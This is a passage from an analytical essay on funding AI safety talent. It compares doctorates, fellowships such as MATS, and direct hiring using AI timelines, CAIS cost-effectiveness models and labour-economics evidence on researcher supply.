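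Lawsen argued that an individual's decision to do a doctorate depends so heavily on how well the person suits the particular program that forecasts of when AI will arrive make little difference. As an example, he used forecasts from the site Metaculus, whose users at the start of 2023 gave a 9% chance that AI had already met the site's criteria for general intelligence and a 41% chance that it would not do so until after January 2029. On those figures, a career delayed by six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so a doctorate that slightly more than doubled someone's impact would be worth it. The forecasts are out of date, but the reasoning still applies. It also takes into account that someone who skips a doctorate does not get the same career six years earlier, because the first years of any other path are also spent learning the basics.

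One commenter replied that Lawsen had not supported the claim in the title. The commenter argued that if transformative AI is now expected sooner, the right number of people doing doctorates has probably fallen, and the field should require a better personal fit before recommending one. Lawsen answered that he doubted it was wise to decide centrally what share of people should do what. That is a fair answer to a student, but a funder who sets the number of doctoral places has to make this decision. The funder can rank applicants by fit and use its forecast to decide how far down the list to go.

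Another commenter objected that Lawsen had valued all work before the deadline equally. The safety community was growing by at least 40% a year, and if it was still growing by 10–20% when AI arrived, community-building work would be worth 10–20% more for each year earlier it was done. Research also benefits from an earlier start because some steps must follow others, so 100 people working for one year would achieve much less than ten people working for ten. Lawsen accepted the point but listed effects that favor later work. People working close to the deadline will have a better idea of what the AI will look like, and research leads may become more useful as the field fills with juniors who need direction. A doctorate also mostly removes the least productive years of a career, so comparing it to a delay of the whole career is a poor comparison. Neither estimated the net effect.

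### The option to leave early

A student who can leave a PhD does not have to commit six years on the basis of one forecast, which is the main argument of *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*. Applying takes between a few days and a few weeks, plus about $80 for each application, and a student who later finds something better can leave to do it. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* lists being locked in among the reasons against, but it was written by someone who had planned from the start to reconsider partway through, and who did leave. The obstacles to leaving are less binding than a contract would be. Quitting feels like failure, and a disappointed supervisor may become warier of the next student who cares about AI safety.

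Leaving a doctorate is also easier than starting one. A student who sees forecasts of transformative AI move earlier can leave within weeks, whereas someone who turned down a place and then sees them move later must apply again and wait most of a year. But being able to leave helps only if the forecasts change early enough. Lawsen noted that if a student's forecast shortens because AI has just arrived, it is too late to switch.

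A timely warning is most valuable to students whose training is least useful in itself, because they gain the most by leaving. Suppose a student has finished three years of the doctorate described earlier when it becomes clear that transformative AI is a year away. Staying would produce six months' output, and leaving for a full-time safety job might produce nine, a gain of only three months. If the doctorate were on an unrelated topic, staying would produce no safety research, while leaving might produce six months' output once the student had learned the subject.

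If a funder pays year by year, a student who leaves a five-year, $600,000 doctorate after two years frees $360,000 for other work. If the student leaves for a safety job, the funder also gets useful research that another employer pays for. But the student chooses when to leave and where to go, and the best-paid job may be on a team that makes AI more powerful. The Future of Life Institute tries to address this by requiring its fellows to donate half their pay from certain AI companies.

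A funder could also reserve the right to stop paying if it comes to expect transformative AI sooner. Doing so would save money, but the offer would be less attractive to good students, many of whom choose a doctorate because it is more secure than a series of short grants. The funder would also often leave the right unused. In the example with even odds on a fast and a slow path, two years without transformative AI raise the probability of the slow path from 50% to 71%, which is a reason to keep paying. It might be better to guarantee the stipend and offer a few months' bridging money to any student who wants to leave for urgent work.

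### Fellowships, engineering jobs and moves from other fields

A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked in the comments whether short timelines were a reason to prefer direct research. Asya Bergal, who wrote the essay and works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programmes, replied (as abergal) that people often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year, including some university students, so most capacity-building looks good even on very short timelines. Bergal has seen far more of these careers than most people, but also has reason to remember the successes. Bergal refers to "many cases" without saying how many people took longer or never got there, and counts policy, communications and running organisations as useful work.

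Data from MATS give the claim some support. MATS (2026) analysed a survey of its alumni from the third quarter of 2025 and broke down publications by each respondent's latest cohort. Of the 33 people from the eighth cohort, the newest, about 12 had published something since the programme. Of the 30 from the seventh, which had begun only the previous winter, 22 had. In most of the older cohorts the share was between 64% and 100%. This is consistent with a steep output profile, in which most fellows produce a first paper within a year of starting. However, the numbers are small, and MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to answer. Total output is also more modest than these shares suggest, at more than 150 papers from 446 fellows over four years, or roughly one for every three people.

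Most fellows also appear to stay in the field. MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Such figures depend heavily on who responds and what counts. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), which covers an earlier survey, reported that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, but only 46% of alumni had responded. If none of the others were doing alignment research, the true share would be 36%. A reader of the Coefficient Giving essay noted that the 78% consisted of 49% who had a job or internship in alignment and 29% who were doing research independently, the route Gleave considers worst for learning. At the time, MATS listed only three alumni who had gone into making AI more capable, though a more recent comment from its side puts the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at eight to one.

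There are two reasons not to apply these figures to fellowships in general. The first is that MATS is highly selective. It made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants for its tenth cohort. On its main technical track, it scored applicants on research skills and technical ability before mentors ranked them. People who pass that test can already program and have usually done some research, so a year from entry to useful work doesn't include the time they spent learning those skills. A course that takes most of its applicants will admit people who need longer to become useful and who are less sure they want to stay.

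Second, the 80% retention figure does not measure the fellowship's effect, because it would include people who were going to take a safety job anyway. When alumni explained how MATS had helped them, 32 cited increased skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do. A stronger CV may only help one capable applicant get a job that another would have taken, although it can also help an employer choose better. MATS could test the fellowship's effect by comparing the careers of applicants on its waiting lists with those of the fellows just above them.

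The evidence on people who go straight into research jobs comes from individual careers. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, finished a bachelor's degree in 2020 and spent a year on three AI safety internships. By his own account, the first was of little use to the world and the second "not particularly impactful", but they showed him what the work was like. He then joined Anthropic, where he had an excellent mentor and found the kind of research that suited him. Adam Kaufman did his MATS fellowship at Redwood Research, took time off university to continue and has worked there since. People this able seem to produce little in their first year but may produce a good deal in their second. Competition for these jobs is severe, so most applicants cannot count on getting one.

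Researchers from other fields can contribute even sooner, since they already know how to run a project. There is little evidence of what happens after their three to twelve months of retraining, and the best-documented case is as much about management as research. Ryan Kidd became interested in AI risk during a physics doctorate in Australia, took an introductory course and joined the pilot of MATS. He sent its organisers a document on how to improve the programme and has helped run it since late 2022. When estimating the benefit of a transfer, a funder should subtract what the person would have achieved by staying in their old field. A reader of the Coefficient Giving essay asked, for example, why someone who has spent a decade feeding the homeless should work on AI safety.

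### Arrival in two, five or fifteen years

The table shows roughly how much work a person on each route would finish before transformative AI arrives, measured in years of that person's eventual full output. Time is counted from the day the funder commits the money, and the doctorate includes a year's wait to begin. The estimates rest on guesses about how output grows along each route. These guesses are consistent with the evidence above, and they assume that everyone completes the route and stays in the field.

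| Route | Assumed progress | AI in 2 years | AI in 5 years | AI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced researcher from another field | Half output after 6 months, full after 12 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 14.25 |
| Research engineer on a good team | Half output after 6 months, full after 18 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Selective fellowship, then a research job | A quarter after 6 months, rising to full after 24 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 13.75 |
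| Doctorate on a safety topic | Nothing for 2 years, then rising to full after 7 | 0 | 1.25 | 10.75 |
| Doctorate on an unrelated topic | Nothing for 7 years, then full | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If transformative AI arrives in two years, a doctorate started now will finish too late to contribute useful research, and other training is worth funding only for people who are nearly ready to do research. Most introductory courses therefore won't produce research in time, but some current doctoral students still could. A funder could pay students in their third or fourth year to move to a safety topic or spend six months with a safety team.

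If transformative AI arrives in five years, the fast routes have time to produce enough work to justify the training, even for people who need a year or more to become useful. A doctoral student on a safety topic would contribute 1.25 years of work in that time, compared with the engineer's four, so each year of the student's work would have to be 3.2 times as valuable to match. An exceptional student with the right supervisor might manage that, but a typical student will not, and a student whose doctorate is on an unrelated topic cannot.

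With fifteen years, the doctorate needs to make someone only 30% more valuable than the engineer, or 75% if the topic is unrelated. If Gleave is right that engineers seldom learn to set a research direction, a good programme could well meet the 30% threshold. The possibility that a student never finishes raises that threshold somewhat. Gleave's remark that a ten-year timeframe leaves five years for research holds only if AI takes the full ten years. If ten years is the median and the yearly rate is constant, there is a 29% chance that AI arrives within the first five.

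A funder who cannot tell these cases apart can pay for the short route first. Gleave recommends that some future doctoral students first spend a year or two as research engineers, since they would learn to carry out projects faster and begin the doctorate more independent. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also advises an internship, fellowship or job beforehand. If transformative AI arrives early, the person has already contributed, and if it doesn't, they can start the doctorate knowing whether they like research. The main risk is that they never go back, because a stipend feels much smaller after an industry salary. Topping up the stipends of people who return would reduce that risk.

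## Comparing the cost and yield of the two kinds of funding

A funder who knows how soon each person will contribute still has to estimate the value of that contribution and compare it with the cost. The most explicit attempt is a set of models that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, commissioned and released in July 2023. The models compare programmes for students and professionals with paying researchers directly. Prices and the field have changed since, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful because it shows which assumptions determine the result.

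### The quality-adjusted research year

The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in the machine learning community. The scientist is at peak productivity and studies adversarial robustness, which means making AI models hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) converts different people's work into scientist hours. A professor's hour counts as ten scientist hours, and an hour from an engineer or a doctoral student counts as a tenth of one. The paper also weights research by topic. Research on trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and research that CAIS considers of little relevance to safety counts as zero.

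A person's total is the product of all the weights at each point in a career, added up over 60 years:

QARYs per person = sum of (research time × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The benefit of a programme is this total for everyone who takes part, minus what the total would have been without the programme. Dividing by the cost gives QARYs per million dollars. The unit covers only research, so a programme that trains government advisers would score zero.

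### A stipend, a prize and two salaries

The best-scoring student programme paid stipends to undergraduates for safety research. Its budget was $50,000, which in the model supports about 24 students. The calculation first assumes that each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and that those who do would, because of the stipend, spend the 58 years after graduation on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. That gives 28 QARYs. Replacing the 2% with estimates of who gets into a top doctoral programme and then a research job raises the total to 130, and allowing for the students' ability and more relevant topics raises it to 900. The last step accounts for lower productivity early and late in a career, people leaving AI, and the lower value of later research. It removes 98% of the benefit, leaving 17 QARYs, or 340 per million dollars.

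One example for professionals is the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at a leading machine learning conference that cost $65,000, including $50,000 in prizes. The model includes about 200 entrants, many of them engineers, whose work has a low weight. CAIS guessed that the contest would move 2% of the other entrants' later research towards trojans, raising the average relevance of their work from 5.05 to 5.15. Spread over many careers, this small change yields 26 QARYs after discounting.

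The two baselines pay people directly, one supporting a research scientist for a year and the other a doctoral student for five years. Both people are ten times as able as the average researcher, and the money moves them from an irrelevant topic to research on trojans. The scientist's year is therefore worth 100 QARYs before adjustments, and 84 after a small deduction for timing and productivity. The student's five years would be worth 500 QARYs at the same rate, but they come to only 8.7 because a student's hour counts for a tenth of a scientist's, a student halfway through a doctorate is about half as productive as at their peak, and most of the work comes later.

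| Funding | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Doctoral student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures, a dollar spent on the scientist produces nearly five times as many QARYs as one spent on the student. The other student programmes ranged from 140 QARYs per million dollars for a university group to 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students with a $9 million budget.

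The gap between the two baselines depends mainly on the assumption that a scientist's hour is worth ten of a student's. One defense of this ratio, given in reply to readers who questioned the figures, is that few students become scientists and the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. But citations accumulate over a career, so a large total is weak evidence of how much someone produces in a year. The weight also jumps at graduation from 0.1 to an average of 0.67, partly because some graduates become professors. If a student's hour were worth about half of a scientist's, the two baselines would be equal.

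A higher estimate of the doctorate's cost, however, weakens the case for funding students. CAIS assumed $50,000 a year, well under half of what MIT's department charges for a student today. At $600,000 for five years, the student yields only 14.5 QARYs per million dollars, and an hour of the student's work would have to be worth slightly more than an hour of a scientist's for both kinds of funding to yield the same value per dollar.

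Another reader checked the public code, found everyone's ability set to one, and asked where the factor of ten came from. The factor doesn't affect the comparison between the scientist and the student, because it applies to both, but it raises both relative to the other programmes, whose participants are mostly of about average ability. A scientist of average ability would yield 17 QARYs per million dollars, close to the 19 for a discontinued summer course and far below the stipends.

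The weakest estimates are of how much a programme changes what people work on. A social event at the same conference cost $5,200 and scored 29,000 QARYs per million dollars, the highest of all. A reader calculated that this implied about half a year of extra research per guest, and found that surprising. The estimates came from asking organisers what participants worked on before and after, though CAIS said it would rather have surveyed the participants themselves. CAIS also called its assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone", and found that plausible disagreements about relevance could change a result a thousandfold. Comparing a scientist and a student on the same topic avoids the disagreements about relevance. That comparison deserves the most attention, although it still depends on a ratio nobody has measured.

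### Whether research is worth more now or later

The research discount rate is the percentage by which research loses value for each year it is delayed. CAIS chose 20%. At that rate, a year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, which is about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would value a year today at only 0.23 of a year then. The two views therefore differ by a factor of 26 on the value of the same student's work.

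If each year of delay reduces the value of research by 20%, an endless career starting now is worth five years of present research (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5). The same career starting in eight years is worth 0.84 of a year. On that assumption, a funder should prefer one year of work by an equally good researcher today to the undergraduate's whole career, before considering costs or the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

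CAIS gave early neglect as its reason for the 20% figure. New topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, and a researcher who joins a field of three people can influence its direction far more than one who joins a field of 300. CAIS suggested that if work on interpretability had begun a year earlier, the topic might have 20% more researchers by now. It thought even 30% was plausible.

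The opposing view is that the best safety research must wait for more advanced models and better concepts. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* partly agrees, expecting research on power-seeking to become more relevant once AI agents are established. But it argues that models in 2023 already showed forms of deception, and that methods for testing models would carry over to new designs.

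Neglect is a good reason to hurry when someone is opening up a new topic, but a weaker one when the money adds one more person to a topic that already has hundreds. The field as a whole has also become much less neglected. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts a few dozen people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025, growth of roughly 50% a year. A funder could reasonably use a high discount rate for an established researcher with a new agenda and a low one for work that will still be needed whenever it is done, such as testing each new generation of models.

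The ranking depends on the rate. Higher rates favour programmes for professionals over those for students. Among the student programmes, they favour the university group, which includes doctoral students who will produce research soon. At very low rates, the undergraduate stipends rank first overall and the university group ties for last among the student programmes.

CAIS also treated short timelines as a reason for a higher discount rate. A funder who already multiplies each year's research by the survival probability should leave that reason out, or it will count the same risk twice. If the 20% discount rate reflects neglect alone and transformative AI arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, research delayed by five years keeps 33% of its value after discounting for neglect, 61% after discounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first, and 20% after discounting for both.

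### The case for recruiting others

Stipends and prizes score well because they cost little per person and are credited with decades of later research. The multiplier argument for recruiting has the same structure, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges that it needs two premises. Any direct work the recruiter gives up must be worth no more than the recruit's, and recruiters must be able to persuade people as talented as themselves. The essay mostly sets the first premise aside and offers evidence for the second.

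80,000 Hours illustrates the argument with BlueDot Impact, whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot's seven staff would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

The result depends on the assumed 10% and on counting whole careers. If the courses only brought a tenth of those people into the field six months early, they would have added about 50 years of work. A team of seven could have put in more than 30 years of its own over the same period. That would be a modest return, and smaller still if some graduates took jobs that other good applicants would have filled. 80,000 Hours argues that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the second best, so those hires would still bring some benefit.

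Coefficient Giving's surveys are the main evidence that people can be persuaded. It ran the first in late 2020, and *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021) reports results from 217 people who were working on, or interested in, what the funder considered priorities for the long-term future. They were chosen because the funder or its advisers expected their careers to do an unusual amount of good. Nearly 90% of those invited took part, and each was offered $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

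The survey answers suggested that recruitment efforts differed much less in importance than Rose had thought they might. Before the survey, Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts would matter over 100 times more than the rest. When respondents could also credit individual people for their largest influences, organisations received about 40% of the credit, conversations and other direct contact about 30%, books and other writing 15%, and groups and discussion platforms 10%. A funder would struggle to buy some of these influences, such as a well-timed conversation.

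The survey also suggests that recruitment takes longer than its advocates sometimes imply. On average, respondents first heard of the relevant ideas in 2015, and they often seem to have taken two to four years to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. They spent some of that time at university, and people who discover AI safety today may move faster.

In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents credited something the team was funding. 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%) came next after university groups. Far fewer people named programmes that teach research skills. Of the 329 respondents, six named MATS, seven named Redwood Research's technical bootcamps and five named an online course on AI safety. Most of the influences dated from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new or did not yet exist, so its low share is little evidence of its effect now. But the survey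 is better evidence that recruiting changes what people decide to work on than that training makes them good at it.

Neither survey can show what a success costs, because the respondents to both were already in the field or close to it. Rose described the 2020 results as mainly about success stories, with very little on people who started down the path and turned away. Most of the influences recorded in that survey dated from 2015 to 2018. The respondents' own estimates are also hard to check. MATS gives the same warning about its alumni survey, treating claims about the programme's effects as the alumni's subjective view.

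### What a new researcher costs

Following everyone who took part in a programme gives a better estimate of its yield than asking those who succeeded. Holton (2024) did this in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, which studied a programme that puts newcomers into small research teams. Of 101 people from three online camps, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety beforehand and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project. After Holton removed those who already had research experience in related fields, eight people remained, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

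A survey gave a wider range. Four of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal, but the figure would be 1.6% if none of the people who didn't reply had been converted. Holton settled on 5–10%. At that rate, with about 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost $6,000 to $60,000. Holton's central range was $12,000 to $30,000. Supporting an existing researcher through a charitable fund cost about $80,000 a year.

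The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors are former participants, although Holton worked independently. A more serious limitation is that nobody assessed the quality of the research. The low cost per researcher also covers only part of a researcher's training. One former participant said that after four months on a camp project they had attended two MATS programmes and then spent about a year on independent research, with more than eight months of funding left. If the camp, MATS and the provider of the research grant each count this person as a researcher they created, each will understate the full cost of producing one.

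Applying the CAIS weights also sharply reduced one of Holton's estimates. In a comment, Holton first supposed that each new researcher would do ten years of quality-adjusted work for $30,000, which gives 333 QARYs per million dollars. Another commenter pointed out that this ignored the 20% discount rate and the low weight on engineers. Correcting for both reduced the figure to about 75, and a three-year delay before the person entered the field would halve that.

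That would put the camp level with the doctoral baseline and far behind the scientist, but the comparison is unfair. The baselines include a factor of 100 for exceptional ability and a highly relevant topic, and Holton's estimate includes neither. If the camp's new researchers also worked on trojans, their score would rise tenfold to about 380, above the scientist's. We can compare two programmes in QARYs only if the same person sets the weights for both.

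### Who pays for the career that follows

Most of these comparisons also count a trainee's whole career as a benefit but leave out the salaries paid after training, which makes training look far cheaper than it is.

The CAIS doctoral baseline, by contrast, counts nothing after graduation. If the same student stayed on the topic for life, with the weight of 0.67 that the model gives the average graduate, the later career would add about 98 QARYs even at a 20% discount rate. Counting this research, which the training grant does not pay for, would raise the doctorate's score from 35 to about 430 per million dollars, before allowing for people who leave. The doctorate would go from a fifth of the scientist's value to two and a half times as much.

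To see the effect of the salaries themselves, suppose that an established researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, and that a doctorate costs $120,000 a year for five years. The graduate then does research as good as the established researcher's, at the same salary. As in the earlier example, the fast and slow paths to transformative AI are equally likely, every career ends 30 years from now, and all payments stop if transformative AI arrives. The table shows the cost of each expected year of research for these two options and for a $60,000 fellowship that takes a year to make someone fully productive.

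| What the funding adds | Expected years of research | Cost per year if others pay later salaries | Cost per year if the funder pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by an established researcher | As many as the funder buys | n/a | $200,000 |
| A career after a five-year doctorate | 5.6 | $67,000 | $267,000 |
| A career after a fellowship | 7.9 | $8,000 | $208,000 |
| Six months' earlier start after a fellowship | 0.4 | $163,000 | $363,000 |

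Funding a doctorate produces research at a third of the cost of hiring an established researcher if others pay the graduate's later salary, but at a third more than that cost if the funder pays it. The two options are equally cost-effective when others cover a third of the later salary, or two-thirds if half of the students never become safety researchers. Shorter timelines raise the cost of research through the doctorate in both cases. With an 80% chance of the fast path, it is $120,000 if others pay the later salary and $320,000 if the funder does.

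Training adds little to the cost of each year of research if the fellowship creates a whole career. If the fellowship only brings someone into the field six months sooner, training costs 20 times as much per year of research gained. The fellowship is then only slightly cheaper than funding an established researcher, even when another employer pays the new researcher's salary.

Whether someone other than the training's funder pays a trainee's later salary depends on who hires them. An AI company or a government that hires a safety researcher may be spending money that the field would not otherwise have received, while a non-profit may be spending money from the same donors who paid for the training. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work, so many of the people its programmes train will work at organisations it also supports.

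Holton made the same distinction. If a new researcher finds support from government or industry, the funder gets the later research at no cost, but otherwise the researcher competes with existing projects for the funder's money. A reader added that the newcomer will displace the weakest project that would otherwise have been funded. An excellent newcomer can therefore add a lot even when the total budget is fixed, while someone only just good enough to fund adds almost nothing.

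Paying for training also does not commit the funder to paying later salaries. It can wait until the person finishes and support them only if they are better than the alternatives available then. This makes training more valuable than the last column suggests, particularly when some trainees turn out to be exceptional.

Still, a funder that expects to pay its trainees' salaries can't justify training them just because they will do decades of research. The same salaries could pay established researchers in those years, without the cost of training. Training is worth the extra cost if it produces better researchers than the funder could otherwise hire, or if too few established researchers can be hired at any reasonable salary.

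## What extra money for established researchers buys

An established researcher can start work at once, but a funder who hires one may only be outbidding another employer. The economist Paul Romer saw this problem in American science policy, which for two decades had encouraged innovation by giving companies tax credits and grants for research and development (R&D). In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001), he argued that such subsidies raise the demand for scientists and engineers, and can fail completely if the supply does not increase.

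If research needs only people, spending on it equals the number of researchers times their average pay, or E = N × w. When N is fixed, all extra spending goes to higher pay. A company can still hire scientists away from others, but this doesn't increase the total number. Economists more often worry that companies will accept a subsidy and cut their own research budgets. Romer's objection holds even if companies add the whole subsidy to those budgets, because the same people would then do the same work for more money.

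Romer assumed a fixed supply of scientists to keep the argument simple, then considered two replies that defenders of the subsidies might make. The first is that the money also buys equipment. But equipment made up only 5–7% of research spending at universities, and a government that wanted more of it could subsidise it directly for much less. The second is that grants move scientists to better projects, though Romer thought even strong supporters hesitated to claim that officials chose better than companies did. A funder of AI safety can make that claim more easily. If it hires someone who was making AI more powerful, the field gains safety research even though the total number of scientists stays the same.

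Defenders could also reply that higher pay eventually draws more people into science, but Romer doubted that American universities would train them, partly because students knew so little about the jobs. When a research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering what their graduates earned, none supplied the figures, while seven of ten business schools sent them with the application packet. The number of doctorates awarded each year in these subjects did rise from 12,500 in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995, but American citizens accounted for only about 2,000 of the extra 6,500, so most of the increase came from abroad.

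### How a larger budget divides between research and pay

Romer drew on Austan Goolsbee's 1998 paper, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, which used a large survey of American households to compare scientists' and engineers' pay with changes in government R&D spending. Between 1980 and 1984, a defence build-up raised federal R&D spending by 11% relative to the size of the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee estimated that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

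*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a Forbes ASAP column about the study, adds that the data ran from 1968 to 1994 and that electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers also gained. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not gain. This makes it harder to attribute the rises to a good period for engineers in general.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30–50% too high. If so, between 67% and 77% of the estimated effect is real. That loss is serious, but much smaller than in Romer's extreme case. The magazine's summary that most of the money went into higher salaries therefore seems too strong. Employers who receive no subsidy also bear some of the cost. When the government bids up the pay of electrical engineers, a computer maker without federal money also has to pay more and can afford less research.

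More recent evidence from the Netherlands supports this. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, followed Dutch companies from 1997 to 2004 as the government changed a scheme that covers part of researchers' wages. When the covered share rose by 10%, wages rose by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. Some of this increase may come from companies sharing a windfall with their staff rather than from a shortage of researchers, but the effect did not fade.

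The split between research and pay depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of researchers, or in their hours, when pay rises by one percent. Call it e. A 1% rise in pay brings in e% more research labour, so total spending goes up by about (1 + e)%. The share of the extra spending that becomes additional labour is therefore:

e / (1 + e)

The remaining 1/(1 + e) goes to higher pay. The table applies this, using illustrative elasticities, to a field where an established researcher costs $200,000 a year, as in the earlier cost comparison.

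| Supply elasticity | Share of extra money that becomes labour | Labour after the budget doubles | Pay after the budget doubles | Cost of one extra year of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | +15% | +74% | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 50% | +41% | +41% | $400,000 |
| 3 | 75% | +68% | +19% | $267,000 |

An extra year of research costs the field more than one salary because everyone else's pay rises too. A single funder may never notice this, because it hires someone for roughly $200,000 while other employers, whose budgets have not grown, can afford fewer people at the higher salaries. With an elasticity of 0.25, those employers lose four-fifths of a researcher for each one the funder gains.

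Unlike salary money, training adds more researchers when the supply of researchers responds less to pay. Each newly trained person competes for the same jobs and pushes pay down slightly, so some others leave or never join. If total spending on salaries stays the same, each trained person adds 1/(1 + e) of a researcher to the field, where e is the elasticity of supply. That is 0.8 at an elasticity of 0.25 but only 0.25 at an elasticity of 3.

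Together, the two results imply that if graduates are as good as the established researchers, training is the cheaper way to add research when its cost per year of research gained is below w/e, the salary divided by the elasticity. The five-year doctorate in the earlier example cost $67,000 per expected year of later research, so training is cheaper if the elasticity is below 3. With an 80% chance of the fast path to transformative AI, the cost rises to $120,000 and the threshold falls to 1.7. For a fellowship that creates a whole career at $8,000 per year of research, the threshold is about 25, which almost any field would meet. For a fellowship that only brings somebody in six months early, the threshold is 1.2.

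### Why a small field can grow faster than science as a whole

Goolsbee studied professions whose members take years to train. The supply of researchers to a single small field is more elastic because the field can recruit people who already have most of the skills. If 100,000 scientists have training related to a field of 1,000 people, the field can double in size by recruiting 1% of them. Science as a whole can recruit trained people only from other countries and from those who have left research.

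Between 2003 and 2013, retirements and a jump in oil prices sharply raised demand for American petroleum engineers. Census Bureau survey data show that their average pay rose by a little under 25% and their number by 58%, which implies a supply elasticity of 2.4. Data from a survey of employers give 5.7. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018) calculated both figures in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* but regard them as imprecise. They also caution that supply tends to respond more over ten years than over shorter periods, and that a small workforce can grow rapidly more easily than a large one. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, likewise found that the supply of American engineers and enrolment in engineering courses responded strongly to career prospects. Romer's assumption of a fixed supply therefore describes engineering poorly over a decade, though it may be reasonable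 over two or three years.

But much of the petroleum industry's growth came from training. Universities awarded more than five times as many bachelor's degrees in petroleum engineering in 2015 as in 2003, and the most common age of a petroleum engineer fell from just under 50 to under 30. Higher pay attracted many beginners, but it could increase the number of people with 20 years' experience only by keeping some from retiring or bringing others back. A funder that wants established researchers within two years should therefore assume an elasticity well below 2.4, unless it can find them in neighbouring fields.

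The delay in training can also bring people in at the wrong time. Oil prices fell sharply in 2014, and only two-thirds of the following year's graduates found jobs in the industry, compared with 95% the year before. Kuehn and Salzman describe this as a known pattern in engineering. Because courses are long and employers cannot easily substitute other skills, pay jumps before the supply of engineers grows, which can lead to repeated shortages and gluts. In AI safety, a pay rise announced today could attract new doctoral students, but most of them would not graduate until about 2033.

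### How soon subsidies and training pay off

In *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019) graded the evidence on policies governments have used to increase research, though they call the grades highly subjective. The policies closest to a research funder's options are below. "Short run" means roughly the next three or four years.

| Policy | Quality of evidence | Conclusiveness | When the main benefits come |
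|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credits for R&D | High | High | Short run |
| Skilled immigration | High | High | Short to medium run |
| Direct grants for R&D | Medium | Medium | Medium run |
| Training more scientists and engineers at universities | Medium | Medium | Long run |
| Large missions, such as the Apollo programme | Low | Low | Medium run |

Tax credits act quickly because companies that already have laboratories and staff can expand their existing work. A charity cannot offer a tax credit, so direct grants are its nearest equivalent. The table places the main benefits of grants in the medium run, although Bloom and colleagues also name direct public funding among the most productive policies in the short run. Training takes longest, and some of the people trained do not go into research. When Italy let more students take degrees in science and engineering, innovation increased, but many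 of the graduates went into work such as finance.

Skilled immigration is the exception because it quickly adds people who are already trained. A small field can grow in much the same way by hiring from other fields.

Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024), in *Tapping into Talent*, estimated when training overtakes research subsidies. They built a model of an economy in which people differ in talent, family wealth and how much they like research, and fitted it to Danish records of education, income, IQ and patents. They then compared policies that each cost about 0.25% of GDP.

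| Use of the money | Long-run rise in innovation | Average IQ percentile of people with doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0% | 83 |
| Subsidy for R&D | 6.4% | 84 |
| Help with the cost of a doctorate | 9.6% | 87 |
| More doctoral places | 3.8% | 78 |

The R&D subsidy has the largest immediate effect because existing researchers buy more equipment. With twice the budget, help with the cost of a doctorate takes about nine years to overtake the subsidy, and more than ten to reach half of its own final effect. The nine-year figure makes training look slightly better than it is, because it marks when the yearly gains become equal, and the total gains catch up later. In the earlier example with even odds on a fast and a slow path, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived after nine years is only 32%.

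Financial help does much better than extra places in this model because it changes who becomes a researcher without changing how many do. In the model, 2% of the population are talented enough for a doctorate and want to do research but cannot afford it, twice as many as have one. Help with costs lets some of them replace weaker students, while extra places go to people who had narrowly missed out. Denmark's own experience fits this. The government made universities expand doctoral enrolment after 2002, and the average IQ percentile of new students fell by six points in ten years. These students produced more inventions in total than earlier cohorts, but fewer per person.

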